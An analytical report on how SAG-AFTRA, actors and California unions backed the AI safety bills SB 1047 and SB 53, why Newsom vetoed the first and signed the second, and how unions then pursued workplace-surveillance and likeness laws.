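Abrams's donation gave him less leverage than it might seem. He gave $32,400, the most the reelection committee could accept from one donor, and Steven Spielberg and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt gave the same amount, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wealthy Donors Fuel Newsom's $13 Million California Recall Fight*. The committee had raised or held more than $23 million by then, so Abrams contributed about $1 of every $700.

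Hollywood's help against the recall was larger, but much of it probably came from one executive. KQED's *Newsom Staved Off the Recall* reported that the industry gave $3.9 million of the $71 million raised to defend Newsom. Reed Hastings, then co-chief executive of Netflix, gave $3 million, according to Fox Business' *Hollywood mobilizes to protect Gavin Newsom amid recall*. If KQED counted his donation as Hollywood money, the rest of the industry gave less than $1 million. Netflix was among the companies that SAG-AFTRA struck in 2023, so Hastings's money gave the union no leverage over Newsom.

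Organized labor gave far more. By July 2021 it had given about 45 percent of the $39 million raised by the main anti-recall committee, according to a CalMatters analysis that KQED published. But some of the biggest gifts came from teachers' and prison guards' unions, which had no obvious stake in SB 1047.

Newsom's ties to the technology industry went back to his years as mayor of San Francisco. Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Because Newsom could not run for governor again, donors in either industry could mainly help or hurt him in a campaign for another office.

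SAG-AFTRA's best asset was its access to Newsom's office. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland credited Joely Fisher's outreach there with helping to secure the governor's approval of the two replica bills. But the union would need Newsom's signature again in later years, so it had reason to stay on good terms with him even if he vetoed SB 1047.

### September 17

Newsom signed the replica bills at SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles headquarters with Fran Drescher beside him. In the union's announcement, Drescher said that no one should introduce a technology "without extreme caution and careful consideration of its long-term impact on humanity". Her remark could have introduced SB 1047, which the union had endorsed eight days earlier, but she and Crabtree-Ireland thanked the governor without mentioning the bill.

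RightsTech's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs AI Bills Backed by SAG-AFTRA* (2024) put the visit on Monday, September 16, while the Associated Press story *California governor signs laws to protect actors against unauthorized use of AI*, published by ABC News, dated the signing to Tuesday. Newsom may have visited on Monday and announced the signing on Tuesday, when he posted a video with Drescher on Instagram.

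That Tuesday, Newsom was due to talk with Benioff at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. He signed three bills against election deepfakes on stage, admitting that this was a bit of a "stunt". *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, a San Francisco Chronicle story reprinted by Government Technology, reports that he called the bills he signed that day "surgical" and contrasted them with SB 1047.

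Newsom said SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. He worried that signing "wrong bills" over several years would make California lose its lead in AI, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He asked, "What are demonstrable risks in AI and what are the hypothetical risks?" He said he could not solve for everything and wanted to know what he could solve for.

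This distinction weakened the actors' case. SAG-AFTRA had cited its members' experience with replicas and fake nudes as a reason to sign SB 1047. By Newsom's test, that experience was demonstrable harm and supported the bills he had already signed to address it, while an epidemic started with a chatbot's help was hypothetical.

Newsom insisted that he had not decided. After listening backstage to two AI leaders argue for and against the bill, he told the Los Angeles Times (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024) that with bills like this one it depended on "who the last person on the call was". The remark might have encouraged supporters to keep calling. It also offended nobody, which was convenient for a governor who was undecided or nearly decided. The artists published their open letter a week later, on September 24, and Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday,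 September 29, one day before his deadline.

### The misdirection claim

Before the veto, an anonymous source told The Verge that some of the artists suspected Newsom had signed the replica bills to hide a coming veto, which the source described as "intentional misdirection". The account of their suspicion rests on that one source.

Supporting the claim would require evidence that Newsom had decided on a veto before the ceremony and used the ceremony to hide it. A dated draft of the veto message could show the first, staff emails about the timing could show the second, and a former aide might be able to speak to both. No such evidence seems to have become public. The suspicious artists predicted the veto correctly, but Newsom could have decided on it as late as September 28, after the ceremony.

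The known events of that week mostly count against the claim. Newsom voiced his doubts about SB 1047 in front of reporters within a day or so of signing the replica bills, which he would have been unlikely to do if he wanted to keep a veto out of sight. The union's leaders also knew the bill was still on his desk, since their lobbyist had written to him about it.

A milder version of the suspicion is more plausible. Newsom may have expected that pictures with Drescher would make a later veto less politically damaging, whether or not he had decided on one. The Chronicle reporter saw the appearance as part of a "political tightrope" between labor unions and technology companies. Politicians often do this, and it requires no deception.

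### The reasons in the veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) conceded a good deal to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", rejected the view that there was no problem, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. He objected instead to how the bill worked.

Newsom's first objection was to the bill's size threshold. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Jeffrey Bennett, SAG-AFTRA's general counsel, had liked the bill because of this limit. Performers had some reason to agree with Newsom, because the tools that cloned their voices and faces were mostly small. But his objection is a reason to cover more models, and he did not propose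 that. A broader bill would also have burdened the small developers he had worried about at Dreamforce.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in "high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Regulating AI by how it is used is sensible for software that screens patients or job applicants, and union members are among both groups. It works less well for the dangers in SAG-AFTRA's letter. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot at home, and no one would have classified a home as a high-risk environment beforehand.

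Newsom's claim that the bill held large systems to "stringent standards" for even the most basic functions was at best half right. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required companies to adopt, disclose and follow a safety policy. This slightly understated the burden, since the bill also required annual audits and barred some releases. But those duties concerned catastrophic risks, and developers would not have had to justify each ordinary use.

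Newsom's strongest objection was that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. This answered the artists, who had relied on insiders' warnings. But much of that evidence would have to come from testing the models, and SB 1047 would have required those tests. Newsom could still have argued that the state should see some results before it wrote liability rules, though he did not explain how it would get them from companies that preferred to keep them private.

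In their Time essay, Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt misread this part of the message. They wrote that Newsom had claimed the harms were not based in "science and fact", but he used those words to praise the risk management work that federal and state agencies were already doing, and he called the threats real. They also accused him of rejecting a "wait and see" approach while taking one. That criticism was better supported, since the veto left the largest developers with no new safety duties.

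Jason George and Sneha Revanur had asked Newsom to make the companies' voluntary promises binding, but in his veto message he addressed neither this request nor their argument about corporate power. He also did not mention the open-source developers he had spoken of at Dreamforce, though he warned about "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public. Wiener said Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. That is a fair description, although a law can cover too few models and still impose overly strict requirements on each.

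### Newsom's best case

Newsom had done much of what SAG-AFTRA wanted to address the harms performers had actually suffered. Besides the replica laws, he signed SB 926, which made it a crime to distribute realistic fake sexual images that cause their subject serious distress. He also signed SB 981, which requires social media platforms to provide a way to report such images and to remove them, and AB 2013, the training-data law that groups of concept artists and voice actors had supported.

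The Office of the Governor of California described all this in a press release on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). It counted 17 AI bills signed in 30 days but listed 18. One was SB 896, signed that day, which requires the state's emergency services office to study how AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. The union had raised this danger, among others, in its letter, but SB 896 gives the new duty to a state office and requires nothing new of developers.

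After vetoing the bill, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Carnegie Endowment president Tino Cuéllar to help develop "workable guardrails", and he promised to work with the Legislature in its next session. Li had opposed SB 1047, and her involvement did not reassure the bill's supporters. Newsom also promised to bring labor and business together to explore ways to use AI at work, although some unions had wanted limits on the technology.

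If Newsom thought the bill was badly designed, waiting a year for a better one would do little harm as long as no existing model was dangerous enough to matter, which is a reasonable defense of the veto. But his office could have raised its objections earlier, and Wiener said he would have welcomed them "when there was time to make changes to the bill". Newsom said he had offered amendments to a bill on driverless trucks before vetoing it the same weekend as SB 1047.

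### How the unions and artists reacted

SAG-AFTRA responded mildly to Newsom's decision. The Los Angeles Times quoted no criticism of him from the union, which said it would keep working for safer AI. A spokesperson told the newspaper that "the dangers of AI are already being experienced" and that regulation was urgent to avoid "inevitable catastrophes". This was a much stronger claim than that of the AI company employees, who had warned only of what "may soon" happen.

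Lorena Gonzalez, the leader of the California Federation of Labor Unions, was much blunter. She told the same newspaper that Newsom seemed to think even smart regulations got in the way of going fast. "His favorite word is 'innovation,'" she said. But her remarks were about his record as a whole, and she had been fighting him over driverless trucks and a journalism funding deal that left out the journalists' unions. The angriest union statement that weekend came from the Teamsters, who had not endorsed SB 1047. They said his veto of the truck bill helped only "a handful of billionaires in the tech industry."

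The newspaper quoted nobody from SEIU, UFCW or the Iron Workers, and the sponsors' press release on the veto had no statement from any union.

Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt explained the veto by saying "Follow the money." Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, although that covered dozens of other policies. Campaign donations are a weaker explanation, because labor gave more than any other group to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall, and he still vetoed the Teamsters' truck bill two years in a row. Money may have helped technology investors get a hearing, but the governor had also publicly admired their industry for decades.

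The two actors promised to "fight in greater numbers" next time. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, campaigners asked supporters to express their disappointment on social media and tag Newsom.

After the veto, the union and the actors took different approaches to Newsom. In October 2025, SAG-AFTRA's leaders publicly thanked him for signing another law on performers' likenesses. That same month, Gordon-Levitt called him "too scared" to sign a bill on AI and children, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as 'Too Scared' to Sign AI Regulation*. An actor can insult a governor more freely than a union can, because the union sponsors bills every year and needs him to sign them.

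### What the support changed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the support of actors and unions. SAG-AFTRA and the artists joined after the final vote, so they cannot have affected the bill's text or passage. To explain the veto, observers cited in *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, pointed to lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and to opposition from California members of Congress. These opponents had been campaigning against the bill for months before the first actor posted a video.

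The studios and most Hollywood unions had taken no position on SB 1047, and Newsom had just signed the bills that performers needed most. *California governor sides with Silicon Valley over Hollywood* (Miller, 2024) therefore oversimplifies in describing the veto as a choice between the state's two famous industries. Newsom gave the entertainment industry what it asked for on entertainment issues, but he vetoed SB 1047, which some of its members had asked for and leading AI companies strongly opposed.

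Their support may have had more effect on what Newsom offered in place of the bill. The Los Angeles Times suggested that he announced the expert group "perhaps anticipating criticism of the veto", and some of the most visible critics would be movie stars who had campaigned for him. But he also had to answer Hinton, Bengio and the legislators who had passed the bill. He singled out no supporter except Wiener, so it is impossible to separate Hollywood's share of the pressure from that of the other supporters.

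The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and Senator Scott Wiener's office later cited its work in arguing for SB 53. An aide who was present for the decision could say whether the prospect of angry actors made Newsom more willing to set up the group. If it did, even slightly, the actors helped bring about SB 53 despite failing to get SB 1047 signed.

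## Whether the support carried over to SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's second AI safety bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. This time, actors do not seem to have sent him a letter urging him to sign, and SAG-AFTRA does not seem to have taken a position.

That does not necessarily mean the 2024 alliance was over. An alliance can last if the same organizations take public positions again, if the same people campaign again with or without their organizations, if other people take up their arguments, or if the groups work together on different bills.

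### What SB 53 requires

At first, SB 53 mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May 2025. In June, the expert group Newsom had set up after the veto called in its final report for companies to disclose more about the risks of their models. Wiener rewrote the bill around the report and announced the new version on July 9 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

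The resulting law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test their models for dangerous capabilities, decide whether to release them, protect their weights from theft and respond to accidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. About every three months, they must send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller companies that train such models must report critical safety incidents too, but they only have to publish basic facts about each model.

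The law sets no safety standard for the framework, so a company could in principle write an undemanding one and follow it. But critics can read the framework, and the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own rules or misleads the public about them.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
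| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk remained | No prohibition |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, then up to 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |
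| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, unpaid safety advisers, corporate officers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

Wiener told an Assembly committee in July that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill". Its maximum penalty of $1 million is about a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million model, and less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it. Its reporting duty is also narrower. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

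Some of this resulted from late bargaining. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that Wiener accepted at the start of September to meet opponents' concerns. He dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Jason Winshell, a reporter for the San Francisco Public Press, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025).

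The whistleblower rules were the part of the bill closest to unions' ordinary work, and they shrank the most. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees have strong rights. If they show that their warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Engineers on other teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct but may not cover reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 does not protect outside testers hired to probe a model for weaknesses. This narrowing is the main criticism in Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

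Labor kept its place in CalCompute. Three of the 14 seats on the consortium that would plan the cluster go to "impacted workforce labor organizations", and the Speaker of the Assembly fills them. The consortium must also recommend how CalCompute can prioritize the existing public-sector workforce. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), a copy of an early draft, already lists labor organizations among the members, so unions did not have to win the seats again over the summer. But the seats exist only if the Legislature funds the consortium, which it does not seem to have done. Like SB 1047, SB 53 has no rules on digital replicas or layoffs.

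### The organizations on record

Three of the five unions that the sponsors of SB 1047 had claimed as supporters also registered support for SB 53. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the staff summary for the Senate's final vote, lists 48 supporters, including SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the ironworkers' district council. All three are also on the Assembly committee's list from that week. The other two unions, SAG-AFTRA and UFCW, are on neither list.

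| Union | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Letter to the governor and call to members in September; on neither committee list | On neither list; no known statement |
| SEIU | State council on the June committee list | State body on both lists |
| UFCW | Named by the sponsors after the veto; on neither committee list | On neither list |
| Iron Workers | District council on the April list but not the June list | District council on both lists |
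| California Federation of Labor Unions | Named by the sponsors after the veto; on neither committee list | On both lists; spoke in support at the July hearing |

The Federation's support was clearer than it had been for SB 1047, when the main evidence was a parenthetical mention in the sponsors' press release. On July 16 its representative, Ivan Fernandez, told the Assembly privacy committee that the Federation supported SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He was the only union speaker and spoke one sentence. No union spoke when the committee heard the amended bill again on September 11, though that hearing came less than a week after the amendments.

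A group's absence from the committee lists doesn't show that it opposed SB 53, and for SAG-AFTRA it is hardly evidence of anything. The union was missing from the 2024 lists too, because it wrote to Newsom after the Legislature had finished. The lists also have gaps. Senate staff quoted the Chamber of Progress's case against SB 53 at length but left the group off their list of opponents, and they missed Anthropic's endorsement, which Assembly staff printed in full. UFCW may have let the Federation, to which many of its California locals belong, speak for it.

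The National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 the same week as SAG-AFTRA, are also missing from the 2025 lists. Most organizations that joined early, or had lobbyists in Sacramento working on many bills, registered support for SB 53, while most that joined for the last push in September 2024 did not.

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, but the Secure AI Project, an AI safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53. The Action Fund is on neither list of supporters.

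### The people who had campaigned

Two web searches and a news search found no SAG-AFTRA statement on SB 53 and no second artists' letter. The most relevant period is the 16 days between the Senate's final vote on September 13, recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom's signature. The searches did not cover the 2024 signers by name, so they could easily have missed an actor's social media post, but they were much less likely to miss a letter signed by a hundred famous people.

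Other people spoke for SB 53. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action and Steve Newman, a programmer who co-founded the company whose product became Google Docs, testified in July. Olle testified again in September with Adam Billen of Encode, and a lobbyist for Anthropic added the company's support. The California Governor's Office's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), quotes Newsom, Wiener and the three leaders of the expert group, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047.

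Sean Astin's apparent silence on SB 53 is the most telling. In 2024 he wrote Newsom a long personal letter supporting SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA's members elected him president in September 2025, the month SB 53 reached Newsom. In October he and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland issued a statement on a new AI law, but according to TheWrap it was SB 683, which protects performers' likenesses. As president, Astin represented about 160,000 people and had less freedom to pursue a cause of his own.

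Entertainers continued to sign open letters about AI. The A.V. Club's *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection* describes one that Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett, Guillermo del Toro and hundreds of others sent to the White House in 2025, asking it to stop AI companies from using copyrighted work without permission. In June 2026, a letter from SAG-AFTRA members supporting the NO FAKES Act, the federal bill on deepfakes, drew 16,000 signatures, according to Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. That is roughly 90 times as many as the sponsors claimed for the SB 1047 letter. The comparison is a little unfair, because a union can reach its whole membership and the 2024 organizers wanted famous names, but it is a reasonable guide to which subject mattered more to performers.

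### The arguments

Different speakers repeated several of the 2024 arguments in support of SB 53. SAG-AFTRA board member Jason George and Encode's founder had written that AI companies should have to keep their voluntary safety promises. Billen told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would be the first law to "hold them accountable to those promises", according to CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing. Anthropic made much the same point in its letter of support, adding that without such a law companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

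A letter from advocacy groups urging Newsom to sign SB 53 also repeated the comparison with social media. None of the signers named in StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* is a union or an arts group. Crimmins reported that Mark Hamill posted in 2024 that it was "time for California to set the standard". Newsom's office later praised SB 53 as a model for the nation.

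The complaint about corporate power came up again mainly in Olle's testimony on CalCompute. She said that a tiny number of companies controlled the computing power needed for AI, and that Stanford had 300 specialized AI chips while Microsoft had 1.8 million. Nobody at the two hearings attacked billionaires the way the artists had. Wiener stressed how hard he was working to get the industry's views.

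The performers' own argument, that deepfakes were a warning of catastrophic harm from AI, disappeared. When Wiener introduced SB 53 to the committee in July, he set deepfakes aside as the subject of other bills. He no longer needed them as a warning because the expert group's report said that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks had grown. The governor had asked for "empirical evidence and science", so a report from his own experts carried more weight with him than an actor's experience with a different technology.

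The arguments for SB 1047 carried over to SB 53 better than the alliance behind it did. But this is weak evidence that the actors' involvement had a lasting effect, because the arguments were in circulation before any actor repeated them, and Anthropic and Newsom's office could use most of them.

### Joint work on other bills

SAG-AFTRA and the Federation kept working together. In 2026 SAG-AFTRA sponsored SB 1050, which requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. At a hearing on the bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan named the Federation, Common Sense Media and the National AI Youth Council among its supporters, according to CalMatters. The Federation and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, had both backed SB 53. Shane Gusman, who had written the union's letter on SB 1047, testified for SB 1050. Newsom signed it at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters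 on September 16, Random Length News' *New California Law Protects Workers, Requires Disclosures on AI Generated Advertising* (2026) reported. He had signed the replica bills there two years earlier.

This is real cooperation, but unions were supporting one another's bills long before SB 1047. A better sign that the 2024 alliance had lasted would be an AI safety group working to pass a performers' bill, or SAG-AFTRA working to pass another safety bill. Bauer-Kahan named only some of the supporters, and none of those she named works mainly on catastrophic risk.

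In March 2026, SAG-AFTRA's federal priorities diverged somewhat from Wiener's. The union said it "strongly supports" the Trump administration's AI policy framework, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'*, and it praised the sections on likenesses and licensing. But the framework also favored one national policy over separate state laws, according to Fox News' *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy as 'protections for human creativity'*. SB 53 is a state law, and a month earlier Wiener had called the administration's stance on state AI laws "outrageous".

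### Why the campaign was quieter

The campaign for SB 53 had good reasons to be quiet other than lost interest, the most important being that Newsom needed much less persuading. The bill followed the report he had commissioned, and Billen told the committee that the last amendments came partly from negotiations with the governor's administration. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* described his support as no surprise to people who had followed the bill. Movie stars are useful for persuading a reluctant governor, but Newsom's staff had helped write this bill.

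There was also less time to appeal to Newsom about SB 53. He took a month after the final vote to decide on SB 1047, and the artists published their letter on the 26th day. He signed SB 53 on the 16th day after its final vote, so a similar letter planned for late in the decision period would have come too late.

The industry's public opposition was also milder. Assembly staff counted 19 opponents of SB 1047 in June 2024, and Senate staff listed eight for SB 53. In July, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan congratulated Wiener on the shorter line of people waiting to object. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would drop its opposition if Wiener made further changes. At the September hearing, a Republican legislator asked why the large platforms had not taken a position.

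This can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53 still faced opposition that a celebrity campaign could have countered. Government Technology reported that some of the industry's largest companies put millions into a late campaign against the bill. The Senate's final vote was also nearly as divided as the year before, at 29 to 8 compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047.

The change of sponsors may have mattered too. In 2024 reporters had to arrange interviews with the SAG-AFTRA actors through the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53. But Encode, which claimed much of the credit for recruiting the actors, sponsored both bills. It either did not ask them again or got little response, and nobody involved seems to have said which.

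SAG-AFTRA's own bills only partly explain why it apparently sent Newsom no letter supporting SB 53. Its bill SB 683 was awaiting his signature at the same time, which gave the union a reason to avoid annoying him. But two of its bills were also awaiting his signature in September 2024, when it wrote to him about SB 1047. It stayed on good terms with him after the veto. A photograph that StateScoop ran with its article on SB 53 shows Crabtree-Ireland beside Newsom in October 2024, four weeks after the veto, as the governor announced a large expansion of the state's film tax credit. A letter in favor of a bill he plainly liked would therefore have carried almost no risk for the union in 2025.

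When Wiener dropped audits and contractor protections from SB 53 at the start of September, a public objection from the unions might have made those concessions harder. SAG-AFTRA was well placed to object to the loss of contractor protections, since its members work from one short job to the next. No union seems to have protested publicly. The three unions on record as supporters may have accepted the cuts to get the bill signed, or they may not have followed it closely enough to react within a few days.

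Wiener predicted in February 2026 that the audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027. An audit bill would probably revive much of the industry's opposition, and its sponsors would again have reason to ask the actors for support.

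## The unions' own AI priorities and the dispute over state law

No union sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53, but several of the same unions sponsored other AI bills. Sponsoring a bill takes more work than signing in support of one, so it is a better measure of their priorities. Most of the bills they sponsored limit either how employers use software to monitor, discipline or replace workers, or how anyone uses a performer's voice or face. These limits don't depend on how capable or expensive the software is.

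Unions also had to take a position on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Preemption threatened both kinds of rule as well as SB 53.

### Workplace rules

The California Federation of Labor Unions' main AI bill of 2025 was SB 7, by Jerry McNerney, a Democratic senator from Stockton. It dealt with automated decision systems, software that turns data about people into a score, ranking or recommendation. On October 3 the Federation and 36 other organizations urged Newsom to sign it in a letter posted by one of the signers, the digital rights group EFF (2025). They wrote that Amazon delivery drivers had reported losing their jobs over traffic jams and locked apartment complexes, and that apps had cut off nurses who missed a shift because they were sick.

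SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers before using such software for employment decisions. A person would have had to review any decision to discipline or fire someone and find evidence to support it. Workers could also have requested a year of their own data.

SEIU's state council, UFCW's Western States Council, and IATSE's California council and two of its locals signed the letter. IATSE, the film crews' union, had stayed out of the fight over SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA did not sign. SB 7's human review covered only discipline and dismissal, and actors usually lose work by not being hired rather than by being fired by software.

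Newsom vetoed the bill that month. He called it "overly broad" and said it would prevent even innocuous uses of AI, according to the CalMatters commentary *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance*.

The Federation responded with a threat at a news conference near the state Capitol on February 4, 2026, held by its president, Lorena Gonzalez, and Liz Shuler, the president of the national AFL-CIO. They brought union leaders from other states, including Iowa, which traditionally votes early in presidential primaries, and Georgia and North Carolina, which were trying to hold their primaries earlier. Newsom was in his last year as governor, and most people expected him to run for president in 2028. Gonzalez said union members would not have "a lot of motivation to walk precincts", or canvass door to door, for a candidate who ignored what was taking away their jobs.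 Piedmont Exedra's *‘Be on the right side of history’* (2026), a reprint of CalMatters' news report, adds that the Federation planned to sponsor or support two dozen AI bills that year.

No union is known to have threatened Newsom over SB 1047, but in 2026 the Federation put the election help he most wanted from unions at risk to push for bills on firing, layoffs and surveillance.

In its background paper for the event, the Federation called AI "the biggest existential threat facing working Americans today". People who work on AI safety normally use "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, but the Federation's examples were surveillance, wages set by software and the replacement of workers. The complaint about corporate power was much the same as in 2024. In a joint letter to Newsom, the union leaders wrote that the future could not be left to the "unchecked whims of profit driven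 technology corporations and billionaires", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers*. Newsom's spokesperson replied that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that protected workers "without killing jobs or innovation".

#### How SB 947 works

McNerney's new bill, SB 947, kept the human review from SB 7 but dropped the requirement that employers warn workers before using the software. Under the version described in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), a staff analysis for a June 10 hearing, an employer could not rely only on software to discipline, fire or deactivate a worker (as when an app cuts off a driver). If the employer relied mainly on software, a human reviewer had to investigate independently, using sources such as personnel files, the worker's output or witness interviews. If the reviewer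 could not corroborate the software's result, or found it misleading, the employer could not use it against the worker.

The worker would then get a written notice that software had played the main part in the decision, and could ask for the data behind it. The state labor commissioner, public prosecutors, workers and their unions could enforce the bill. The civil penalty was $500 per violation, and workers could also sue for damages. Unions could waive the bill's requirements in a contract that included its own protections.

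A delivery driver whom the software marked down for lateness would have benefited from such a review, because the reviewer might find that a road had been closed. The version in the June analysis covered independent contractors as well as employees. It applied regardless of who had built the software and whether it was a frontier model or a simple statistical formula.

SB 947 drew wide opposition because of its wide reach. SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of AI developers, whereas nearly every employer in California might one day use software to rate its workers. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed both bills, and hospitals, grocers, farmers, school administrators and county governments also opposed SB 947. The business coalition said that even the smallest employers would face costly lawsuits over any misstep.

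Most of the organizations on the June list of SB 7's supporters were unions. SAG-AFTRA and the groups that had sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 were not on it. The list probably understates the bill's support, since SEIU and UFCW had backed SB 7 but were also missing. Still, unions had endorsed both of the AI safety groups' bills, and as of June those groups had not registered support for the Federation's most prominent bill.

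#### What Newsom signed

On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed SB 947 and several other workplace AI bills. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called this a victory, but some of the bills had become much narrower by then.

| Bill | What supporters first sought | What Newsom signed, as the Federation described it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | In SB 7, human review plus notice before an employer used the software | Human oversight and corroborating data before AI is used to discipline or fire |
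| SB 951 | 90 days' notice of AI layoffs affecting 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce | More information for workers about AI layoffs, and a state study of AI's effect on hiring |
| AB 1331 | In 2025, no employer surveillance in off-duty areas, including workers' homes and vehicles | No AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms |
| AB 1883 | Limits on several kinds of workplace surveillance tool | No use of AI surveillance to infer emotions or collect neural data |

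The change to SB 951 probably matters most to workers about to lose their jobs. Senator Eloise Gomez Reyes's February version would have given them 90 days' notice to look for other work. The Federation's summary of the final bill does not mention this notice, which suggests that Reyes dropped it. AB 1331 was more clearly narrowed, since few employers were likely to defend AI cameras in bathrooms. Two other bills, AB 1898 on notices about workplace AI and AB 2027 on workers' data, had already failed in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

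The February threat may have helped get the bills signed, but the amendments may have helped too. Newsom had objected to the breadth of SB 7, and its successor was narrower. He also had a presidential campaign to consider, even without the news conference. Shuler said that companies had spent millions of dollars trying to defeat the bills. The unions lobbied for them through two legislative sessions, far more work than any union is known to have done for SB 1047 or SB 53.

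### Likeness rules

SAG-AFTRA's own bills concerned performers' voices and faces. California already let people sue over commercial use of their likeness without consent, but a lawsuit can take years, which is too slow to stop a fake advertisement that does its damage in days. SB 683, which Newsom signed in October 2025, lets a judge order the material taken down early in the case, generally within two business days.

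Random Length News reported that SB 1050, by Senator Angelique Ashby, requires advertisers to disclose explicitly when a performer is AI-generated and bars them from continuing to run ads that break the rule. The law does not ban synthetic performers or require anyone to pay for them. A consent rule would make little sense, since a synthetic performer copies no particular person who could consent. The union therefore tried to make synthetic performers less attractive to advertisers, which may protect some jobs for human actors. In the 2023 strike, it had won only notice and a chance to bargain over synthetic performers.

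The union's largest campaign was for a federal law, the NO FAKES Act. In *Spring 2026*, the union's president, Astin (2026), told members that the act would create the first comprehensive intellectual property right for individuals in their image, likeness and voice. People who produced, hosted or shared an unauthorized digital replica could owe damages, according to Fox News. The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, but Congress had not acted on it by March 2026. The union publicized its 16,000-signature letter in June, the week of a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on the subject. "Unchecked AI can ruin lives," Astin said in a statement that Fuster quoted.

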